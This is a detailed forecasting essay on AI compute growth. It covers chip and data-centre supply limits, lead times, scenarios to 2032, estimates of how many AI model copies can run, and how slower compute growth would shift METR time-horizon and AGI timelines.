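These expansions must be financed before they bring in revenue. Capital spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and it absorbed most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. Patel's model projects $11 trillion of spending from 2024 to 2029, of which about $5 trillion would have to be borrowed. He expects that much borrowing to raise interest rates for everyone. Meta has borrowed at 5–6%, and he thinks it would willingly pay 8%, a rate that governments, banks and makers of ordinary goods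 might struggle to afford.

Investment also reaches the start of the supply chain slowly. Making the chips for a gigawatt data centre takes 3.5 EUV tools, which cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre itself costs about $50 billion. Those figures suggest that ASML and its suppliers should expand much faster, but they have been through earlier booms and busts, and Patel says they were slow to believe the forecasts. Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for EUV tools, only recently accepted that it needed to supply enough for 100 tools a year.

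### Why the largest developers can outgrow the world for a time

The growth factor of a developer's compute is the growth factor of the world's compute multiplied by that of the developer's share. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the industry's because they can outbid other buyers. Patel estimates that a megawatt of compute costs $10–15 million a year to rent and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one.

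A share can't grow for ever, and Patel's figures allow a rough date for the end. Each company began 2026 with about 2 gigawatts and was on course to end it with more than 5, so suppose that both triple every year:

| Year | Their combined capacity at year end | They add | The world adds | Their share of new capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 12 GW | 8 GW | 30 GW | 27% |
| 2027 | 36 GW | 24 GW | 50 GW | 48% |
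| 2028 | 108 GW | 72 GW | 70 GW | 103% |

Tripling therefore becomes impossible in 2028, and would probably stop earlier because Google, Meta and Amazon want chips for themselves. Patel thinks the two companies would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt to win 70% of the new capacity that year, and that they could afford less if safety concerns kept their best models off the market.

If they got 60% of new capacity from 2028 on, their combined total would grow 2.2-fold that year and 1.7-fold in 2029. Better chips would make their computing power grow faster than that, but their growth in gigawatts would keep falling towards the world's rate. Epoch AI calculates that, from that point, the whole industry's capital spending would have to more than double every year to keep up the fourfold yearly growth in computing power that OpenAI managed through 2025. It thinks this is feasible only if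 AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

### The lead-time argument

In September 2025 Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow because investors are unlikely to commit a trillion dollars at once without knowing what it will earn. They would rather invest in stages and wait to see the return on each. The wait gets longer as the stages get bigger, because a buyer of $30 million of computing can rent existing chips immediately, while a $300 billion investment may need new fabs.

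| Investment in compute | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a fab | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced fab | 4–5 years |

When Epoch AI made its projection, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion in a little over five years, around 2030. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase adds about a year of lead time. With these longer lead times, Epoch AI put the date at around 2035.

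A five-year delay makes sense if the waits add up over successive rounds, even though going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold steps. Suppose each 2.2-fold round takes a year plus whatever lead time the growth so far has added. The first round then takes 1.2 years, the fifth takes 2.5, and the whole increase takes a little over ten, about five years longer than it would with no added lead time.

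The date is sensitive to the assumed lead time. Epoch AI gives a year in its main argument but eight months in a later caveat, where it says that four is also plausible. The same calculation from mid-2025 gives:

| Extra lead time for each tenfold increase | $1 trillion of compute reached |
|---|---|
| None | Late 2030 |
| 4 months | Mid-2032 |
| 8 months | Early 2034 |
| 12 months | Late 2035 |

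Spending in 2026 has so far been evidence against the argument. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Its spending would reach about $31 billion in 2026 with a first round of 1.2 years, or about $35 billion at the old growth rate of 2.2-fold a year. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026.

Lead times did get longer, as Epoch AI expected, but investors started each stage before the previous one had paid off. Google paid deposits on turbines for 2028 before the 2026 data centres had earned anything, and memory buyers signed contracts that run to 2030. When stages overlap like this, a long lead time delays each project without slowing the growth of total compute. Epoch AI had acknowledged that its assumption that investors must wait for returns was open to challenge. But if returns disappoint, companies will already have committed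 money to several years of construction.

### Three paths to 2032

The world's stock of AI chips was about 31 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 and had grown 2.6-fold in a year, so 50 million is a reasonable estimate for the end of 2026. The simplest projection multiplies that estimate by 2.6 every year, but it soon exceeds the EUV ceiling.

Comparing growth in chips with EUV capacity requires converting that growth into gigawatts. The 30 gigawatts that Patel expects for 2026 correspond to about 30 million new H100-equivalents, or 1 million per gigawatt. OpenAI's electric power tripled in 2025 while its computing power quadrupled, which suggests that a gigawatt supports about a third more computing power each year. On these figures, 2.6-fold annual growth would take about 230 gigawatts of new chips in 2029. All the EUV tools in the world could make only about 185 gigawatts, even if they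 made no chips for phones or PCs.

The three paths below therefore start from gigawatts added. In 2028, for example, the first path adds 70 gigawatts at 1.78 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, or 124 million. This raises the total from 117 million at the end of 2027 to 241 million, a growth factor of 2.1. The disrupted path assumes that chips stop improving during the two bad years.

| Year | Trend continues | Trend slows | Disruption |
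|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2.3× (50 GW added) | 2.3× (50 GW) | 2.3× (50 GW) |
| 2028 | 2.1× (70 GW) | 1.8× (50 GW) | 1.1× (10 GW) |
| 2029 | 1.9× (95 GW) | 1.6× (50 GW) | 1.1× (10 GW) |
| 2030 | 1.8× (115 GW) | 1.5× (50 GW) | 1.4× (30 GW) |
| 2031 | 1.7× (135 GW) | 1.4× (50 GW) | 1.6× (50 GW) |
| 2032 | 1.6× (155 GW) | 1.4× (50 GW) | 1.7× (70 GW) |
| H100-equivalents at end of 2032 | 2.3 billion | 970 million | 540 million |

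The first path follows Patel's forecast to 2029 and then increases annual additions by 20 gigawatts each year. Even on this path the growth factor falls every year, because additions that grow by a fixed amount become smaller relative to the stock. The evidence for the path is strongest up to 2028, and comes from TSMC's building programme, ASML's expansion and the long-term memory contracts. After that, the path depends on funding. At $50 billion a gigawatt, the additions of 2032 would cost almost $8 trillion, roughly eight times the industry's spending in 2026.

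On the second path, companies keep building at the 2027 rate, which costs about $2.5 trillion a year. Rising interest rates, local opposition to data centres and investors' doubts all make this path more likely. So does a warning that S&P might downgrade Nvidia, because a downgrade could lead Nvidia to cut its funding for smaller cloud companies. After 2028 this path is the more likely of the two unless AI revenue grows fast enough to pay for the first. The stock of compute would still grow almost 20-fold in six years, but the slower growth would push back many forecasts of AGI.

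The third path could follow from a war over Taiwan, a credit crisis or a national ban on data centres. Its start in 2028 is arbitrary. The main evidence for it is the industry's dependence on TSMC, whose packaging DIGITIMES expects to handle 85.8% of high-end AI chips in 2027. A smaller disruption had already begun by late 2026, when the United States tightened its export rules and Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping its AI servers to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Buyers elsewhere can take those servers, so this mostly changes where the compute goes, whereas a stoppage at TSMC would reduce the total.

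### The slowdown that CSET expected in 2022

Forecasts of a compute slowdown have a poor record. In 2022 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much computing power as a landmark model of 2012, which is growth of about 5.3-fold a year. CSET was almost certain that this rate could not last and wrote that "the impending slowdown may have already begun". Its reasons were that training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large models caused data congestion between processors.

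Taken literally, the forecast was nearly right. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest language models has since grown four- to fivefold a year, slightly slower than before. But anyone who planned for a substantial slowdown was badly wrong. Newman reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022.

Each of CSET's limits was looser than it looked. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, brought in customers and investors, so developers could pay for much larger training runs. Chip supply grew quickly because the industry was already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and factories could switch to AI designs. The limit on coordination between processors loosened the least. Patel says Anthropic trained Mythos on less than 200 megawatts at a time, though it had gigawatts available, partly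 because it is hard to make separate clusters work together.

CSET wrongly treated AI's share of money and chips as close to its limit when it was still tiny. Epoch AI's lead-time forecast has also been too pessimistic so far, which is a reason to distrust any forecast of a slowdown in the next year or two. The case for a slowdown around 2028 is stronger than CSET's was, because AI already uses most of the world's DRAM and cannot repeat the shift of supply from other products that allowed it to grow after 2022.

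## How to work out how many copies can run, and when there will be enough

To estimate how many workers' output a supply of chips can produce, a forecaster divides the chips' total compute by the compute needed for one worker's output. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy by dividing the tokens OpenAI's chips could process in a day by the tokens a human worker processes in a day. The median estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

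### Epoch AI's count, step by step

Epoch AI estimated how many tokens OpenAI processes a day from both its hardware and its usage. For the hardware estimate, it started with 1.1 million H100-equivalents and assigned 44% of them, about 480,000, to inference. At their full rated speed, these would carry out about 8 × 10^25 operations a day, but Epoch AI assumed that inference achieves only 5 to 30% of that, which leaves around 10^25. It guessed that GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, used 50 to 300 billion weights per token. At two operations per weight, each token takes 100 to 600 billion operations, so the chips could process very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

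To estimate usage, Epoch AI assumed that ChatGPT handled 4 billion messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, or 16 trillion tokens. It added a quarter, or 4 trillion, for developers who reach the models through OpenAI's programming interface (API), for a total of 20 trillion. The addition was too small, since OpenAI announced in the same month that its API was processing 6 billion tokens a minute, or 8.6 trillion a day, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption*. The error matters little compared with the other uncertainties. Combining the two estimates gave Epoch AI a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

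Epoch AI measured human work by the speed of thought, about 380 words a minute, because people think far more than they write or say. That comes to 240,000 tokens over eight hours, and 19 trillion tokens divided by 240,000 is about 80 million workers.

A GPT-5 token may accomplish less than a token of human thought, though. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens, so matching an eight-hour day would take 800,000 to 8 million. At that rate, the 19 trillion tokens would supply 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining both conversions gives the median of 7 million.

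A digital worker here means as much output as a person produces in a day, so one copy that runs around the clock, or faster than a person, counts as several workers.

Dividing by the brain's estimated computing power gives a much smaller number. If a brain needs 10^15 operations a second, 10^25 operations a day would be enough for only about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI says this is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is only about 60 times larger.

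All these counts cover only tasks that the models can do. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees (*Our latest work*). PitchBook's *Machine Economy Rising* (2026) estimates that AI could affect about $20 trillion of work, only about 1% of which goes through agents.

### The same count for late 2026

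Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's capacity grew from 2 gigawatts to 5 during 2026, as Patel expected, and a gigawatt now supports a third more computing power, it has about 6 million H100-equivalents. Half of them, 3 million, would be for inference, over six times as many as in the original count.

Epoch AI's figure of 19 trillion tokens a day on 480,000 chips works out to about 40 million tokens per chip per day. At that rate, 3 million chips would process 119 trillion tokens a day. That is plausible, since PitchBook reported that Google processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens in May 2026, or 103 trillion a day. With 3 million chips and no other change, OpenAI could deploy about 44 million digital workers.

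Each row below changes one input and keeps the others at their middle values:

| Input | Range | Digital workers | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference chips (H100-equivalents) | 1.9–4.4 million | 28–64 million | 2.3 |
| Share of rated speed that inference reaches | 5–30% | 18–108 million | 6 |
| Operations per token | 100–600 billion | 18–108 million | 6 |
| Tokens per human workday | 240,000–29.5 million | 4–500 million | 120 |

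The answer depends far more on how many tokens it takes to match a human workday than on anything else. The low estimate is Epoch AI's figure for human thought. The high estimate comes from a study quoted in Milkweed's *Compute as People*. The study's agents read about 29 million tokens and wrote half a million in each eight-hour run, and the estimate assumes that such a run is worth a human's day.

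Much of this spread comes from whether people count tokens reread from the cache. In the gotree example, the agent used about 380 million tokens, of which 375 million were reread from the cache. An engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks for the job, so each human workday corresponds to 4 to 38 million tokens with the rereading, or 65,000 to 550,000 without it. Rereading cached text takes almost no arithmetic, so a forecaster who estimates supply from operations, as Epoch AI did for the hardware, should leave out the cached tokens. A forecaster who starts from a company's announced usage should probably include them.

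Other counts differ for similar reasons. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a personal blog post, puts the world total at 6.8 million digital workers in early 2026, slightly fewer than Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI alone. It assumes that each worker needs 57.6 million output tokens a month, or 2.9 million per working day, which is 12 times Epoch AI's figure for thought. One of its three methods also starts from the $90 billion a year that customers pay AI providers, so it leaves out work they would buy only at a lower price.

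In October 2026, Jason Li calculated that the memory shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. A developer with a tenth of that memory could run 3 to 17 million frontier agents.

### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

A developer can run the same model as many slow copies or as fewer fast ones. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, works through both extremes for 1,000 specialised inference chips that a leading developer might have in 2027. Each chip would have 17.8 terabytes of memory and read it at 720 terabytes a second. The model has 10 trillion weights, which take up 5 terabytes.

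To run as many copies as possible, the developer puts the whole model on each chip and fills the rest of the memory with users' stored context. After the weights and a reserve of 1.8 terabytes, each chip has 11 terabytes left for context, enough for 440 copies, so the 1,000 chips run 440,000 copies. To write one token for every copy, a chip reads the weights and all the context, 16 terabytes in total, so each copy gets 720 / 16 = 45 tokens a second.

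To run the copies as fast as possible, the developer spreads the model over ten chips and serves only ten copies on them. Each step now reads 5.3 terabytes at ten times the bandwidth, so each copy generates about 1,350 tokens a second, 30 times as many as before. However, the 1,000 chips now run only 1,000 copies, 1/440 as many as before. Total output falls about 15-fold because fewer copies share each reading of the weights.

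If human thought runs at 380 words a minute, Epoch AI's figure, the slower setting is about five times as fast as a person and the faster one about 160 times. Suppose that a project takes 1,000 human workdays, 20 of which must be done one after another. The 440,000 slow copies would need 30 hours for those 20 days of work and would finish the rest almost immediately. The 1,000 fast copies would finish the whole project in a little over an hour. The slow copies are far better for answering millions of unrelated requests, so a count of copies means little without their speed.

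Dean forecast that by the end of 2027 the leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its compute. But a later table in the same document gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, which is about 2.6 times less total output. In both versions the company uses most of its compute elsewhere, partly because Dean thinks that with more AI researchers there wouldn't be enough compute for their experiments.

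The hardware part of the forecast has held up well so far. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025 and 40 million a year later. The actual figures are about 20 million for 2025 and probably 50 million for 2026. The number of copies depends much more on the AI 2027 scenario, in which the best model shrinks from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion during 2027 while it goes from a superhuman coder to a superintelligence. Dean warns that these later estimates depend far more on the scenario's rapid progress.

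### Chips left over from training

Some forecasters estimate how many copies of a model can run from the chips that trained it, since the developer can use them to run the model once training ends. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did this for GPT-4. Training took about 3 × 10^25 operations over 115 days, or 3 × 10^18 a second. Generating a token takes about 10^12 operations, so the same chips could generate 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at ten tokens a second each. Davidson expected the number of copies to rise tenfold with each generation, because developers increase both model size and training data, and only model size raises the computation needed per token. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has used the same reasoning to predict millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

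This is the argument for a large compute overhang. With different assumptions, the method gives anything from about 40,000 to 300 million human equivalents.

Memory can sharply reduce the number of copies. Meta trained its Llama 3 70B model on about 24,000 H100s. If each chip generates 2,000 tokens a second, the cluster is fast enough to run 1.2 million copies at 40 tokens a second, or 50 per chip. But if each copy keeps 4.5 gigabytes of context in memory, as Kimi K2.6 does for a long prompt, an 80-gigabyte chip has room for only 17. That limits the cluster to about 400,000 copies, and fewer once the model's weights take up some of the memory.

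The method also assumes that the AI needs no more tokens than a person would. If it needs 1,000 tokens where a human needs one, Davidson's 300,000 copies do the work of 300 people.

Freeing the training chips adds less than the argument suggests, because developers already use many of their chips for inference. OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between inference and everything else, so stopping all training and research would at most double its inference. Anthropic uses about a third of its compute to serve users and could at most triple that. A developer could gain more by renting other companies' chips, since OpenAI used only about 11% of the world's running stock at the end of 2025. A company whose AI could do any remote job could outbid nearly every other customer, but long contracts would slow it down. A thousandfold overhang would therefore have to come mostly from each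 copy needing little compute.

### How long until there is enough

If R is below 1 when a capability first appears, the remaining question is how fast it rises. Suppose that the supply of compute is multiplied by g each year and the compute needed for the same work is divided by e. After t years the ratio is

R × (g × e)^t

Setting this equal to 1 and taking logarithms gives the wait:

years = ln(1/R) / (ln g + ln e)

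If the chips can run 1% of the copies people want, R is 0.01 and ln(1/R) is 4.6. Dean projects that a leading developer's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year. With an illustrative e of 5, the wait is 4.6 / (ln 3.4 + ln 5), or 1.6 years. If only the compute supply grows, the wait is 3.8 years.

Both rates are uncertain. World computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, but only 2.6-fold in the latest year, and on the supply paths above, growth slows to 2.1-fold or less in 2028. For e, the compute needed for a fixed capability fell about threefold a year in Gundlach and colleagues' data. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of a given performance had fallen much faster, about 13-fold a year since 2023 across five benchmarks. Some of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, which g already includes. Dividing out Dean's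 1.4-fold yearly gain in computing per dollar leaves about 9-fold, and falling profit margins may account for part of that.

| Years to go from R = 0.01 to R = 1 | No fall in need | e = 3 | e = 5 | e = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 3.4 (leading developer) | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| g = 2.1 (world in 2028, trend continues) | 6.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| g = 1.4 (world in 2031, trend slows) | 13.7 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

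The date depends on the logarithm of R, so large errors in R change it little. With g = 3.4 and e = 5, a tenfold error in R moves the date by about ten months, and going from one end of Epoch AI's 750-fold interval for digital workers to the other moves it by only 2.3 years. A forecaster should therefore put more effort into estimating e than into finding the exact value of R.

Milkweed made a similar projection without the formula. If inference costs fall tenfold a year, compute that could automate 1% of knowledge workers in 2025 could automate 10% in 2026 and all of them in 2027. The formula gives the same two years with R = 0.01, e = 10 and no growth in supply. The projection covers only compute. AI has not automated close to 10% of knowledge work in 2026, so something other than compute must have been the tighter limit.

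The formula assumes that people want a fixed number of copies. If that number grows by a factor d each year, ln d must be subtracted from the denominator. Google's monthly token count rose from 1.3 quadrillion in autumn 2025 to 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, or about 4.7-fold growth a year. If demand for copies grew that fast, the wait would be 3.6 years instead of 1.6. At the tenfold yearly growth that Google's count showed earlier, it would be almost nine years, and if e were also 3 instead of 5, supply would barely catch up at all.

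It also treats the developer as the only supplier. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. Once an open-weight model has the capability, using the whole running stock instead of OpenAI's 11% would multiply supply by nine and shorten the wait by about nine months.

The growth rates won't stay constant either. Supply grows more slowly after 2027 on every path above, and the compute needed for a capability may fall fastest just after it appears, as it did for the highest scores in Gundlach and colleagues' data. Restrictions on risky models, the time companies take to reorganise their work, and any need for robots add delays that better chips don't shorten.

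### The case that early AGI will cost too much

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) set out the opposite view from the overhang argument in unusual detail in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest that defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and they also required it to be in use at scale by 2043.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" multiplies ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps, and gets 0.4%. Two of them concern compute. The paper gives a 16% chance that running the equivalent of one human would cost under $25 an hour, and a 46% chance that companies would build enough chips and power plants. The other eight cover algorithms, fast learning, robots, regulation, war, pandemics, depressions and delays caused by AI itself. Someone who was certain that compute would be plentiful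 but accepted those eight estimates would still get only about 5%.

The 16% rests on a high estimate of how much computation the brain does. Carlsmith's central figure was 10^15 operations a second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised it to between 10^20 and 10^21. They multiplied it by a thousand because a real neuron is far more complex than one in a neural network, and by another hundred because neurons compute even when they don't fire. If an H100 does 10^15 useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, one human-equivalent would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. Getting that down to $25 an hour would take a 10,000- to 100,000-fold reduction. They expected hardware to supply a factor of 10 to 100, and gave roughly a one-in-five chance that AGI would need at most a thousandth of the brain's compute.

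Current models already do some long tasks with far less compute than the paper estimates for a brain. The gotree agent occupied chips rated at 3 × 10^14 to 4 × 10^15 operations a second, at least 25,000 times below that estimate. Including failed attempts, it cost about $0.30 to $3 for each hour of engineering it replaced. This is one software task with automatic tests, and AGI by the paper's definition would have to do nearly everything. The result is still strong evidence against starting from a full imitation of the brain, and the paper allows that AGI might need much less.

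Their other mistake was to treat the compute that AGI needs as one fixed unknown number. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, as it has for existing capabilities, and hardware improves by the 27% a year that they measured, a cost of $2.5 million an hour would fall to $25 in 8.6 years, and a cost of $250,000 an hour would take 6.9 years. Both periods would begin only once somebody had built such a system.

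Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast started from one of the lower brain estimates, 10^15 operations a second. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that the forecast's guesses about the compute AGI would take still fit AI's progress well. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes the retrospective as saying that Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and computing per dollar, but that algorithmic progress ran at 200% a year, far faster than they had assumed.

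The paper's chip forecast was also too low. In early 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that Nvidia's AI chips used about 20,000 wafers a year. They gave even odds that the industry could make 2 million a year for AGI within about 15 years. At Patel's 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, the 30 gigawatts he expected for 2026 would use about 1.65 million. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also gave 67% odds that companies could supply 100 gigawatts for AGI by 2043. On Patel's forecast, the additions from 2026 onward pass that total in 2028.

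The paper's doubts about the most demanding cases still look right. If AGI needed 20 million wafers a year, it would take nearly every EUV tool the world is likely to have in 2030. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a forum discussion of the paper, a co-author answers the objection that early AGI could speed up the building of factories. An AGI can't help build the chips that its own training requires, so only weaker or more expensive predecessors could help.

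The overhang view and the costly-AGI view differ in their guesses about R on the first day, and much of that difference depends on the scale of use. Suppose the first AGI arrives at the end of 2027 at a company with Dean's 15 million H100-equivalents, and half of them run it without a break. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers have around 10,000 staff, so one test is whether each of them could have a copy. Another is whether the company could do 10% of the world's work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that this 10% is a trillion hours a year, which would take 114 million copies running around the clock at human speed.

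| H100s per copy | Copies | R for 10,000 staff | R for 10% of the world's work | Wait for 10% of the world's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 million | 750 | 0.07 | 1.0–1.5 years |
| 10 | 750,000 | 75 | 0.007 | 1.8–2.7 years |
| 1,000 | 7,500 | 0.75 | 0.00007 | 3.4–5.2 years |

The shorter waits are for g = 3.4 and e = 5, and the longer ones are for g = 2.1 and e = 3. Today's agents are close to the top row, where the company can run far more copies than it needs itself, but there won't be enough for the wider economy for a year or more. A first AGI might get its ability from thousands of parallel attempts at each problem. It would then be nearer the bottom row, and its developer couldn't run even one copy for each of its own staff.

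## How compute growth moves forecasts of when AGI and ASI are first built

The waits in the last table begin when somebody first builds the system. How much slower compute growth would delay that depends on how closely capability follows compute.

### From compute growth to time-horizon growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a link between the two. They measure capability by METR's time horizon and use four quantities:

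- H, the time horizon
- T, training compute
- E, experiment compute
- A, the multiplier that algorithmic progress adds to training compute, so that A × T is effective compute

Their model has two equations. One makes the time horizon depend on effective compute, through a function F that can have any smooth shape:

H = F(A × T)

The other gives the speed of algorithmic progress:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

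Here λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as methods improve.

The rest is easier to follow with growth counted in doublings per year. Suppose that 1% more effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ%. Doublings of A and T both double effective compute, so they add up:

doublings of H = γ × (doublings of A + doublings of T)

Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experiment compute outruns the algorithms, this ratio rises and algorithmic progress speeds up. If the algorithms get ahead, the ratio falls and progress slows down. Growth therefore settles at the point where the top and bottom of the ratio rise equally fast:

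doublings of A = (λ/β) × doublings of E

At recent growth rates, Whitfill and colleagues expect progress to get halfway to this steady rate within months. They also assume that training and experiments take fixed shares of a developer's R&D compute, so T and E both grow as fast as the total. Putting the pieces together gives

doublings of H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × doublings of R&D compute

From 2019 to 2025, both time horizons and R&D compute grew at steady rates, so the multiplier γ × (1 + λ/β) must have stayed constant. If it remains constant, time-horizon growth is proportional to compute growth.

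OpenAI's R&D compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, about 1.7 doublings (3.3-fold) a year. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, 1.7 doublings of compute bring another 1.6 doublings from better algorithms. Multiplying the total of 3.3 doublings by γ gives 1.5 doublings of the time horizon a year, or one every eight months, close to the seven months METR measured.

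If compute growth halves, from 1.7 doublings a year to 0.86, time-horizon growth halves too, and a 7-month doubling time becomes 14 months. Halving in this sense means going from 3.3-fold growth a year to 1.8-fold. Because OpenAI's time horizons and compute grew at about the same rate, a forecaster can convert one into the other directly:

| Yearly growth in a developer's R&D compute | Time horizon doubles every |
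|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| 1.8-fold | 14 months |
| 1.4-fold | 25 months |

The lower three growth factors all appear on the slower supply path above, between 2027 and 2032. A developer whose share of the world's chips is rising would see its compute grow faster than that path.

### The evidence from Llama and Qwen

For models built with the same algorithms, the theory predicts that plotting the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of training compute gives a straight line, with a slope γ that should be the same for every model family. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two open-weight families that each come in several sizes. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

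Whitfill and colleagues fitted a single slope to 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each pairing of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation that the starting levels left over, a "shared-slope R²" of 0.906. The line flattened for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the largest versions had too little data for their size and gained less from their compute. They therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training error, which raised the R² to 0.949.

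A slope of 0.454 means that ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long if the algorithms don't change. The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two families, and a curve that bends downwards fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive.

The test also supports only the link from training compute to time horizon. It can't show that slower growth in experiments would slow algorithmic progress. If algorithms kept improving at their old rate while compute growth halved, the time horizon's doubling time would rise from 7 months to about 9.4 instead of 14. Running the model backwards gives it indirect support. The observed growth in time horizons and training compute implies that algorithmic progress is about 3.5-fold a year, which matches an earlier estimate, but the 95% interval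 runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

### A forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported. They assumed that computing per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate and that growth after 2030 would stay at the 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

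The forecast is that AI will complete one-month tasks with 50% success in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would if compute had stayed on trend. A simple extrapolation also gives 2029. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, and it would take 6.2 doublings to reach a month of work, or about 167 hours. At seven months per doubling, that takes 43 months, until early 2029.

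The later date requires a sharp slowdown. About four of the 6.2 doublings happen before 2028. If the last two take until 2033, each lasts more than two and a half years, which corresponds to compute growing only about 1.3-fold a year. If the growth rate instead halved at the start of 2028, one-month tasks would arrive in mid-2030.

At 80% success, AI reaches one-month tasks seven years later than on the old trend. The 80% time horizon is shorter than the 50% one, so more of its growth has to happen after compute growth slows. If it is a quarter as long, it is two doublings behind, and two doublings take 14 months at the old pace but more than five years at 1.3-fold compute growth. For the same reason, longer tasks are delayed more than shorter ones.

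### The assumptions behind the delay

The model's strongest assumption is that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems doing research speed up progress without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues say the model holds only if compute is the bottleneck, or until such an acceleration begins.

In a check that counts human researchers as well as compute, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so a 7-month doubling time becomes about 13 months. The check covers only slow growth in human staff, and AI workers could multiply much faster.

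The forecast also depends on γ staying constant at far larger amounts of compute than anyone had used by 2025. If the slight bend in the Llama and Qwen data is real, each further doubling of effective compute adds less to the time horizon, and the delays get longer. AI would then reach one-week tasks at 50% success seven years late instead of two.

Developers can partly offset a slowdown by moving chips from inference to R&D. If a company that splits its compute evenly between the two stopped serving users, its R&D compute would double once. Under the proportional rule, this would double the time horizon once, equal to 14 months of progress at the halved rate. But the company would lose its revenue, so only a smaller shift is realistic.

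### METR's trend in 2026

METR estimates an agent's time horizon by running the agent six times on each task and fitting a curve to its success rates. When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. The time horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth in 2024.

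The measure has been hard to maintain. In January 2026 METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even on the enlarged set. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

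The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. One untested bias is that METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and hide some of the growth.

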